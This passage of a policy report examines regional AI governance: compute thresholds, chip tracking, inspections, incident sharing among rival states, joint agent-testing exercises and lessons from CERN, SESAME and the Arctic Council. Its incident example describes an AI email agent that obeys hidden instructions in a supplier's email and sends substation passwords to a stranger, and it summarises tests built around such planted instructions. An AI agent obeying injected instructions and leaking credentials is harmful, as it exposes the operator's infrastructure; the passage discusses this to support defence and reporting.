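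Regulators also have to decide what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise over time, because the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Ansari cites researchers who want the EU to raise its figure to 10²⁶ for a similar reason. If the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall. A single number fixed in a regional treaty will probably fail at both purposes within a few years, so a technical committee should be able to change it without ratification.

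Developers can also shift computing from training a model to running it, which the thresholds don't count. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best, can do more without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a system that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. The paper also finds that none of the existing threshold rules attaches a duty to the computing done when people use a model.

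### What a region cannot see

A company in Jakarta can rent chips in the United States and train a model there. Site visits and satellite images in Indonesia would not reveal this. The cloud provider's billing records would, and Ansari considers such records usable now, but an American provider has no obligation to show them to ASEAN. The company can also split the work among several providers. ASEAN could require its own companies to report training abroad, but it would have to trust their reports. The EU is in a better position because its AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a developer puts on the European market, wherever it was trained.

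Most regions also import their chips. Nvidia would have to supply the software for location checks on its own products, and it might run the timing servers as well. Avellar and Grunewald, writing for American export officials, propose that US officials pick chips at random and ask the owners to send them to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, perhaps starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Those countries' governments might well want the results themselves. A country that relied on Huawei's chips would have the same difficulty with China.

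Limits on training compute don't stop countries from downloading advanced models, which most countries in Africa and Southeast Asia are much more likely to do than train their own. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. The files of the leading downloadable models total around a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A regional body can test such a model after its release and warn members, but it can't recall the copies.

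Inspectors are scarce even in rich countries. The US administration has requested $450 million for its export control bureau in 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald still expect the bureau to be short of resources. They suggest that private auditors do much of the checking. An AI body might struggle to borrow inspectors from industry as ABACC does, since many of the people who understand large AI clusters work for the cloud companies it would inspect.

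Barnett also expects that some governments would refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. If an agreement exempted those sites, a member could move 10,000 H100s onto a base and complete the run in the example within 289 days without breaking access rules. Inspectors might instead count the chips entering and leaving the base and measure the electricity going in, as inspectors at Brazil's Resende plant tracked the uranium entering and leaving covered machines. These checks would limit how much computing the base could do but would not reveal its purpose, so they would only partly reassure a rival that feared a particular use.

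### Trade secrets and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, a worldwide treaty that took effect in 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. From 1995 members negotiated a protocol to add verification. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would require governments to declare relevant laboratories and factories, host occasional visits to randomly chosen sites, and accept an investigation if another member accused them of a violation.

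The United States rejected the draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials objected that inspectors could learn commercial secrets from drug and biotechnology companies, and details of the country's defences against biological attack. They also said the protocol would not catch cheats, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous organism in ordinary equipment and destroy the evidence quickly.

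AI companies could object that on-site inspections would put their models at risk of theft and reveal little about how their computers are used. The file that holds a trained model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and an inspector who copied it would have nearly everything that money paid for. The racks in a data centre look the same whether they are training a permitted model or a forbidden one.

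One way to protect sensitive information during inspections is managed access, which lets the host hide it but requires the host to help inspectors answer their question in some other way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide treaty, a host can cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers, and inspectors can choose at random which buildings to enter. In a data centre, inspectors could read serial numbers, check that chips work and examine power records without seeing any code, customer data or model files.

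Managed access has worked in thousands of routine inspections at chemical plants, where industry helped to shape the rules in advance. But in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection for a suspected violation. The rejected biological protocol also included managed access, and the United States still considered the risk too high.

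Inspectors can use cryptographic hashes to check which model a developer is using without holding a copy of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can practically rebuild the file from the code. If a developer gives inspectors the hash of a model that has passed its tests, they can later check whether it matches the hash of the model in use. The developer could also submit hashes of the copies saved during training, which would commit it to one record of the training run before it knew which part inspectors would choose to replay.

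Harack and colleagues propose running the replay and the tests in a data centre that both sides inspect and secure. Only agreed answers, such as whether a model passed, could leave it. Like ABACC, the data centre would serve as a buffer between two governments. The rivals would have to agree on who made the chips inside, and many states would not trust either American or Chinese ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on processors that both sides trust, but it does not address undeclared computers.

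Baker and colleagues see plausible solutions to every technical obstacle they identified, but say that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. The American complaint that inspections would not catch cheats is therefore stronger for AI at present than the complaint about trade secrets. Managed access can already protect most secrets while inspectors count chips, but inspectors can't yet use it to establish what the chips were used for.

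### Treaty designs and what a region could run alone

The most detailed recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who work at MIRI, want to stop AI development well short of systems that outperform people at everything. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. The researchers accept that the political will for this doesn't exist.

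At the speed used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who stayed just under the size limit could not easily break the ban. The same chips would reach 10²² operations in 18 days. The limit would apply to many universities and perhaps to ASEAN's shared computer, which could equal about 60 H100s or only four, depending on the numerical precision its quoted speed refers to. Satellites can't find a cluster of 16 chips, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory.

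Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals of this kind. Four would ban training above a certain limit, but the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, which shows how little agreement there is about where the danger starts. The proposals focus mostly on chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites will fail first as training gets cheaper, and that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if a state tried hard to hide them.

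Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies more on rewarding compliance. An international agency would certify each country's rules for advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. This would give importers a strong reason to let inspectors in. The scheme works only if the chip-producing countries take part, and it would have little influence over a state that makes its own chips.

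A region could run several parts of these schemes without outside help. It could keep a register of large data centres, buy commercial satellite images, collect electricity records, send mixed teams on site visits and test downloadable models. The EU already has a satellite centre in Spain that analyses images for its foreign and security policy. Most regions would need American or Chinese companies, and probably their governments, to cooperate on chip tracking, metering and foreign cloud records.

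A few regions have more influence over the supply of chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and two of the three makers of the fast memory these processors need are South Korean. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that builds the machines for printing the finest circuits. If Taiwan and South Korea found a way to join the same East Asian body, it could track many chips from the factory. The EU could make sales of ASML's machines conditional on inspections.

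ASEAN does not control the supply of chips, but it may be able to offer verification in return for easier access to them. American officials worry that buyers in Southeast Asia pass chips on to China, and a regional register backed by site visits could give Washington a reason to approve exports more readily. Members would then benefit from making accurate declarations even if they distrusted one another. India and Pakistan would probably have to start with a more limited arrangement. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, without inspections, under an agreement not to attack those sites. They could add a list of large civilian data centres, which satellites would reveal anyway.

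## Sharing information among members that distrust one another

Governments willing to exchange lists of their large data centres may still be reluctant to share information that satellites can't reveal, such as details of an AI failure at a power company. The table sorts six kinds of information by how much harm disclosure could do, from least to most. The order is a judgement, and one report can belong in several rows.

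| Information | Who holds it | Who would receive it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Universities and companies | Anyone | Learn from it, as it can already |
| Evaluation methods | Government testers and developers | Other members' testers | Get more out of its own models, or measure its progress towards a dangerous skill |
| Incident reports | Companies, then national authorities | Other members' contact points | Embarrass the reporting state or copy the attack |
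| Software vulnerabilities | Software makers and cybersecurity agencies | The maker first, then users | Break into systems that nobody has repaired yet |
| Model details | Developers | Testers under contract | Copy the model or get around its safeguards |
| Military intentions | Armed forces | Neighbours' defence ministries | Prepare an attack or a defence |

Some kinds of information stay dangerous longer than others. A software flaw is little use to an attacker once everyone has repaired it, so a state loses little by publishing the details a few months later. But a stolen model stays useful until better ones are freely available.

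### One incident from detection to follow-up

Suppose a Thai electricity distributor uses an AI agent to answer emails from suppliers. One email contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends a stranger the passwords for remote maintenance. Companies in Malaysia, Vietnam and Cambodia use the same agent.

The distributor notices a strange login and traces it to the agent's records. It tells Thailand's national computer emergency response team (CERT), which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, passes on warnings and serves as the country's contact point for the region. The CERT grades the incident for severity and confidence. Severity is high because the passwords give access to substations. The team has high confidence about how the attack worked but low confidence about who did it.

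The team then edits the report for other countries. It removes the company's name, the passwords, the layout of the network and any guess about the attacker. It keeps the agent's version number, the internet addresses to block and a temporary fix, which is to have an employee approve every attachment the agent sends. A regional team circulates this version, and the other members say within a week whether they have found the same problem. The developer changes the agent, and the Thai team closes the case with a final report.

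The hardest decision is whether to include Cambodia, which Thailand fought twice in 2025. Thai officers might object to telling Cambodia about a weakness in Thai substations. But excluding Cambodia would leave its companies exposed to the same attack, and it could hear about the problem from Malaysia anyway. Thailand could send the fix to everyone at once and hold back the text of the hidden instructions. But a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw from the fix, so Thai companies would want a few days' head start.

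### What the EU and ASEAN have in operation

EU law requires developers of AI models that pose systemic risk to report some incidents to the European Commission (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*). The AI Act requires these reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists them as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's files, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

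Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise products on the market, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights among the incidents that count as serious. When the European Commission published a draft reporting form in September 2025, it expected the duty to start in August 2026, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules, so authorities will probably receive few of these reports before December 2027.

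An email agent at a European electricity company probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because it doesn't control the power supply. The company would report the break-in under EU cybersecurity law instead, with an early warning within 24 hours.

ASEAN's Regional CERT opened in Singapore in October 2024. Singapore is paying $10.1 million to run it for ten years, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024). That is about $1 million a year, a fifth of what Argentina and Brazil spend on their nuclear inspectors. The CERT has eight functions, including passing information between national teams, keeping a list of expert contacts and running exercises. None lets it demand a report from a member or a company. A task force directs the work under a coordinator who rotates among members, starting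 with Malaysia.

The team has had a platform for exchanging warnings since May 2025. It planned to use the platform in an exercise for the first time that October, at a drill for 36 responders from ten ASEAN members, Timor-Leste and five partner countries (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time*, 2025). The partners included China and India, so two rivals could practise on the same system. But the incidents in a drill are invented, and Singapore's announcements don't give the number of real warnings members have exchanged.

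ASEAN does not yet have a common form for these warnings. In its cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030, ASEAN (2026) concedes that differences in definitions and procedures can slow the response to an attack. It lists an incident reporting template and a shared store of threat information only as "potential initiatives". The CERT deals with cyberattacks, so an AI system that wrongly refused thousands of loans would normally fall outside its work.

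The EU can compel companies to report, but the AI Act does not require governments to report failures in their military systems. ASEAN's arrangement connects governments directly, but each government decides what information to send.

### Why the reports are incomplete

Companies often know about an incident before any government does, but they have reasons to keep quiet, since a report can bring lawsuits, lose customers or reveal how a product works. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) reports that governments asked Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door meeting in Singapore in October 2026 to be quicker to report cyberattacks carried out with AI. Most Southeast Asian governments can do little more than ask, since both companies are American.

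Intelligence services also restrict sharing through the third-party rule, under which the recipient normally can't pass information on without the consent of the service that supplied it. If an American agency told Singapore about the attack on the email agent, Singapore might know that Vietnam was in danger and be unable to warn it. The problem is worse in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members have close intelligence ties to different outside powers. Singh (2026), in *Bishkek's real test*, doubts that ten states with "incompatible intelligence systems" can share information through the security centre they agreed to set up.

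Governments can also choose which incidents to report. Suppose one country has 100 AI incidents in a year, detects 60% of them and reports half of those it detects, so it sends 30 reports. A neighbour has 200 incidents, detects 20% and reports a tenth of those, so it sends 4. The second country has twice as many incidents but looks much safer. If the regional body published a ranking based on these figures, it would discourage the first country from reporting so many incidents.

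The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little voluntary reports can reveal. Its members have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories since 1987, but in most years fewer than half took part. The Soviet Union sent declarations while hiding its weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues count the treaty's reliance on self-reporting among its main weaknesses, and note that defectors exposed the Soviet programme.

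A report can also sound like an accusation. If Pakistan told a South Asian body that an attack came from servers in India, Indian officials would probably spend their time rebutting the claim instead of checking the servers. ASEAN's strategy proposes a partial remedy in the form of a joint statement that CERTs are neutral emergency services and should not be attacked, but members have not committed to issuing it.

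### Anonymity, custodians and staged exchange

American aviation has a well-tested way to encourage honest reports. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent accounts of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the regulator has agreed not to use the reports to punish people, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. A regional body could likewise separate the office that collects reports from the authorities that impose penalties.

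Anonymity is harder among eleven states than among thousands of pilots. If only one member runs driverless trains, a report about a driverless train identifies that member. The office could wait until it had similar cases from three members and publish them together, which would work for yearly lessons but not for urgent warnings.

All members also have to trust the office. Singapore hosts and funds ASEAN's CERT, which could become awkward if Singapore were a party to a dispute. Rivals could staff the office equally, as Argentina and Brazil do with their nuclear agency. The office should delete technical details once members have made repairs, because a single break-in could otherwise reveal weaknesses across the region.

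Cybersecurity teams already use tiered access. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender marks a message red for named recipients only, amber for their organisations and clients, green for the wider professional community, or clear for everyone. The protocol relies on recipients to respect these markings in good faith. Intelligence agencies similarly write a short version, without sources or methods, that the recipient may pass on. In the example, such a version would let Singapore warn Vietnam without breaking its promise to the Americans.

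Two states that distrust each other can also exchange secrets a few at a time. Suppose each holds ten reports of software flaws, and a state gains 3 from each report it receives and loses 1 from each it gives away. If they exchange all ten at once, a state that sends nothing avoids a loss of 10 and has no later exchange to lose. If they swap one a week and stop when either fails to deliver, a state that cheats in the first week avoids a loss of 1 but gives up nine later swaps worth 2 each, or 18. In the last week a cheater has no later swaps to lose, and a partner who expects to be cheated then may stop sooner. But new flaws keep being found, so the exchange need not have a last week.

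Swapping reports one at a time does not solve the problem in the earlier power-grid example. A state can tell when a report is missing, but not whether its partner has reported a trivial flaw and kept serious ones secret to use in an attack.

### Research that rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for research that rivals could do together at acceptable risk. It assesses four areas of work for four dangers. Joint work might advance harmful AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about something else, such as a power grid, or give a rival the chance to sabotage shared systems.

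| Area | Example | Main risks | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much compute a training run used | A rival learns about a data centre's security, or plants a hidden flaw that lets it cheat | Less difficult |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States push rules that favour their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Misuse, sabotage and exposure of national systems | More difficult |
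| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | A rival learns how to get more out of its own models, or gains access to the ones tested | More difficult |

Bucknall and colleagues see some room for rivals to cooperate even in the two more difficult areas. Testing for biased or false answers, for example, reveals little of military value, and governments can share general testing software without exposing national secrets. They suggest reducing the risk of sabotage in verification tools by developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

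Countries have helped adversaries with safety before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

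The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and none of the 22 researchers lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution. Their case study is the United States and China, which both already have advanced models. Two states that import their models have less to fear from helping each other catch up, but they might worry more about exposing their power grids. The low-risk rating for protocols covers only agreeing on a form. A government that fills in the form with details of a real attack takes on the risks of sharing incident reports, and perhaps those of sharing software vulnerabilities.

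### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a worldwide group that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). China and Russia are not members. After a pilot in November 2024, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

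The third exercise tested AI agents, and every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the teams gave to two models in nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file with hidden instructions, much like the email in the Thai example. The rest were harmless requests that were easy to handle badly, such as posting a set of messages when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so mistakes did no real damage.

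The larger model passed an average of about 46% of the tasks, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. The best results in the previous exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. The danger is somewhat smaller than the low scores imply, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or, in some tests, by using a tool incorrectly. Each model did the 156 tasks only once in each language, so chance alone could move a score near 46% by about 8 percentage points in either direction, and small differences between languages mean little.

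The disagreements among the human scorers are more relevant to a regional body. They disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and sometimes one saw harm in a record where another saw none. Rivals grading a real incident would have the same difficulty, and also a motive to play down their own failures. The teams also had two AI models score the results. One disagreed with the human scorers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%, usually because the models were more lenient. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason for people to check any automatic grading.

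The teams had to reveal very little to one another. They took most tasks from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU used open-source models and two public benchmarks for a separate set of hacking tests. Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters. Rivals could probably accept an exercise like this, as China and India did when they joined Singapore's test for cultural bias. The exercise is much weaker evidence of whether they would share results from testing an unreleased model.

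The network has since concentrated on how to test models. In July 2026 it published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). Even friendly governments treat this work as partly competitive. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said in February that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

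### Military notices and the Vienna Document

European states have exchanged military information through the Vienna Document, which the OSCE's members adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. Its confidence-building measures lower the risk that states misread one another, but don't limit their forces. Every December, members exchange lists of their units, with locations, troop numbers and main weapons. They give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops. Each member must accept up to three inspections a year. A member that sees unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply.

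Russia found ways around these rules before it stopped cooperating. Exercises held without warning to the troops need no advance notice, and Russia held many of these. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad, just below the number that requires observers, while Western governments estimated far more. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces near its border. Russia did not reply within 48 hours and invaded later that month. The procedure could not stop the attack, but Russia's silence gave other governments one more sign that something was wrong.

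Russia stopped providing its yearly data under the Vienna Document in 2023, but did not formally leave the agreement. It was also blocking the OSCE's budget at the time. Other members kept exchanging their data, so the procedure continued, but without the data most of them wanted.

When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped the treaty's regular data exchange but said it would keep notifying the United States before long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. One likely reason is that an unannounced launch endangers both countries immediately, since the other side might mistake it for an attack, while withholding data on deployed weapons mainly hurts the side that wants the data.

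India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their army operations chiefs since 1971, and a call between the two chiefs ended the fighting in May 2025. But having a hotline does not ensure that a country will use it. After India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline to warn it at once.

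A Vienna Document for military AI could start with a yearly exchange of information on contact officers, policies on who may approve an attack, and the types of autonomous weapon in service. Members could give notice of any exercise with more than, say, 200 drones flying together. The threshold would have to be a number of drones, because an observer can count aircraft but can't see whether software or a person is choosing the targets. The Vienna Document already requires members to show one another new types of major weapon, and a regional version could extend this to autonomous weapons. Members would keep their software, models and target lists to themselves.

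Drones move faster than tank divisions, so the deadline for explaining unusual activity would have to be hours, not two days. For accidents, members could agree in advance on a short hotline message in which the sender reports what malfunctioned, where the drone is heading, whether anyone ordered the flight and what the sender is doing to stop it. An attacker could send the same message to gain time, so a sender could make its report more believable by grounding its other drones of the same type, which the neighbour could partly check by radar. Indian and Pakistani officers already use their hotline for routine weekly calls, so the two armies could add such a message without creating a new body.

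## Keeping technical work going through political disputes

A hotline requires little of the states it connects, so it can survive a year of poor relations. A joint laboratory or a regular exchange of river data requires much more, and a border clash can stop the work even if nobody has a complaint about the work itself. Insulation means the rules and habits meant to prevent this. In the game between A and B, a one-in-four chance that an outside quarrel would end the agreement raised the detection probability needed for cooperation from 0.25 to about 0.67. Even partial insulation would help. If it halved that chance, each state would weigh the next round at 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, and the threshold would fall to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

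### Mitrany, Haas and the meaning of "technical"

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, made the classic case for separating technical work from politics in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought states would never give up their sovereignty all at once, but might hand particular jobs, such as running railways or shipping, to agencies staffed by experts. Each agency would have the members its job required. As people came to depend on these services, governments would have more to lose from war. Scholars call this idea functionalism. Mitrany distrusted regional unions, which he expected to behave like larger states with larger rivalries, so a regional body with one narrow task is closer to his idea than the EU is.

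Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, doubted that anyone could keep technical matters apart from politics. In books published in 1958 and 1964, he argued that steel firms, unions and officials who benefited from a common European market in coal and steel would press for common policies in related fields such as transport, a process he called spillover. But in 1965 President Charles de Gaulle kept French ministers away from European council meetings for about seven months, in a dispute over farm spending and majority voting. Haas later accepted that he had underestimated national leaders.

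Critics of functionalism reply that governments decide which matters are technical and can change their minds. For example, river data stops being routine when one side plans to hold back the river. The Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* likewise warns against assuming that science diplomacy serves the global good, because states use it to pursue their own objectives.

Functionalists claim that technical work can continue through a dispute and that it makes the dispute milder. The historical record supports the first claim more strongly than the second.

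### CERN and Moscow

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with twelve European members, some of which had been at war with each other less than ten years earlier. A historian writing in Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) points out that science diplomacy is much older than the laboratory, though CERN's admirers often present it as the start of the modern practice.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Each member has one vote and pays according to its national income. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so no single member can block it. A member that falls about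 two years behind with its payments loses its vote.

The Soviet Union never joined CERN. Soviet officials suspected that the United States was behind the laboratory, and in 1956 they founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow, with ten other socialist states. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, trace how the two laboratories came to work together. In 1960, three physicists from Dubna spent six months at CERN. In 1967, a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov reached the highest energy in the world. CERN's physicists wanted to use it, and the Soviets wanted CERN's instruments, so CERN supplied equipment for handling the beam and joined the experiments.

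Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, two months after CERN had packed equipment for Serpukhov, in the Soviet Union. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (Albrecht, Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports that the invasion delayed a joint physics school until 1970, but that CERN imposed no sanctions then or after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Before the sanctions discussed in that paper, CERN had cut ties only once, with Serbia and Montenegro in 1992, under a UN Security Council resolution.

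Even during this successful period, computing caused trouble. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Hof and colleagues report that the United States blocked a laser meant for Serpukhov. British computers for the same site caused serious friction between London and Washington and drew in the CIA, according to *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War*.

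CERN treated the full-scale invasion of Ukraine differently. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion began, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023 it decided not to renew its cooperation agreements with Belarus and Russia, which would otherwise have continued for another five years (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Russia ended on 30 November 2024. A Russian spokeswoman called the decision "politically motivated" (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, 2024).

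About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). Around 90 found positions at European or American institutes and could stay. CERN and its partners also had to replace promised Russian equipment worth 50 million Swiss francs and 2.3 million francs a year in running costs.

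CERN kept its separate agreement with JINR, which has 16 member states, so the break was not complete. Existing joint work continues, but the CERN Council (2022) had already ruled out new collaborations and stopped exchanges of money, materials and staff. Supporters of the exception want to keep a channel open, but Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, told Physics Today that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under Western sanctions for helping the military.

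CERN cut off Moscow in 2022 but not in 1968. The politics of its member governments, whose representatives sit on the Council, had changed in between. Its ban on military work was the same both times, so the ban can't explain the difference. Russia was also easy to remove because it was never a member. Its five-year agreement with CERN slowed the break, which gave staff almost three years to find new jobs and hand over their work.

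There is little evidence that CERN reduced Cold War tensions. Albrecht and colleagues mention that talks during a visit to CERN in the 1980s helped delegates to a US–Soviet summit get past an obstacle. Several of them have spent their careers in such collaborations and oppose the sanctions, which is reason for some caution about their account of CERN's diplomatic value.

### SESAME during the war with Iran

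SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan, had a harder task than CERN because some of its members don't recognise each other. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. The laboratory has a synchrotron, a machine that accelerates electrons around a ring to produce intense light, which scientists use to study materials, medicines and ancient objects.

Egyptian and Israeli officials endorsed scientific cooperation at a meeting in 1995, and Germany later donated parts of an old synchrotron in Berlin. SESAME came into existence in 2004 under statutes deposited with UNESCO. Jordan, chosen as host over five other candidates, supplied the land and a building (Lausi, Gillies and Heuer, *SESAME*, 2025).

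The laboratory was always short of money. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each pledged $5 million towards the machine. Iran still had not paid by 2025, and sanctions on its banks were one obstacle. But the pledges encouraged the EU to add €5 million and Italy €1 million, and the laboratory opened in May 2017. Outside support has been essential. European countries also donated most of the beamlines, the stations where scientists use the light.

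By March 2025, scientists had published 133 papers from work at SESAME. This is a respectable output for a centre with five working beamlines, though the ring has room for more than 20. The laboratory had received 1,038 proposals from 45 countries, and its reviewers normally give machine time to 50–60% of proposals. SESAME also aims to bring people together for peaceful ends, but Lausi and colleagues, two of whom work for SESAME, say this aim "remains elusive".

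Users interviewed in Horizons' *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024) give some idea why. One enjoyed working there but called it "just a drop in the ocean" for peacebuilding. Visitors who stay on site get to know each other, but most of the staff live in Amman and take the bus home at 4 p.m.

In 2010, assassins in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists involved with SESAME. Iran blamed Israel but remained a member. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in early 2026, was a far more severe test. DAWN's *Jordan Is Encaged by the Iran War* reports that in the first week Iran launched 119 missile and drone strikes at American military sites in Jordan, and that falling debris injured 28 Jordanians. The Jordan Times (2026) reported that the United States and Iran agreed to a peace deal in June, but that by 12 July American forces were widening their strikes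 again and army engineers were clearing missile debris in Jordan.

SESAME's Council met on 19 and 20 May at the European synchrotron in Grenoble, France. The host, ESRF (2026), still listed Iran and Israel as members, but did not say whether both sent delegates or why the meeting took place there. SESAME had therefore survived the first months of the war with its membership intact. The effect on experiments is less clear. Before the war, SESAME planned a normal user period from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Ankara University's *SESAME call for proposals announcement* (2025). Fighting in the region must have made travel to Jordan harder, and Iranian scientists also had damage at home to deal with. *Researchers express 'grave concern' over attacks on Iranian institutions and science* (Banks, 2026) lists an information technology institute in Isfahan among the sites attacked.

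SESAME's low stakes probably helped it keep operating through its members' political disputes. Iran gains nothing from leaving, and Israel loses little if an Iranian chemist studies a catalyst there. Pakistan's reported inclination to leave suggests that members may also leave without any quarrel, because they don't value the laboratory enough.

### The Arctic Council without ministers

The Arctic Council, founded in 1996, brings together the eight Arctic states and six organisations of Indigenous peoples. Its scientific working groups study matters such as pollution and melting ice. Its mandate excludes military security, and it decides by consensus.

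Russia held the chair of the Arctic Council when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The other seven members paused their participation the following month, and in June they restarted projects that did not involve Russia, about 60% of the total. The Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security* describes how Norway, which took over the chair in May 2023, revived some of the remaining projects. That September, Norway issued rules that let the working groups, including their Russian participants, do business in writing. Eye on the Arctic's *Arctic Council resumes working group meetings, held virtually* reports that all eight members agreed in early 2024 to let the groups meet by video.

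Denmark took the chair of the Arctic Council in May 2025 with plans for 41 projects. Ministers and senior officials still do not meet formally, and working groups do not meet in person. Video meetings that include both Siberia and Alaska fall in the middle of the night for some participants, and remote communities often have poor connections. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said the Council "is not what it used to be" (Eye on the Arctic, *With cooperation under strain, Canada joins partners in defending the Arctic Council's*, 2026). In 2025 a Russian deputy foreign minister thought it premature to speak of a full restoration (Arctic.ru, 2025).

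By June 2026 Denmark had brought officials from the Arctic Council's member states, Indigenous representatives and working group chairs into joint planning talks. Arctic Portal's *Arctic Council tests new consultation model to strengthen cooperation amid ongoing challenges* describes these as the first discussions among all three since 2022. The talks are only consultations, and the members have not resumed making decisions together in formal meetings of senior officials.

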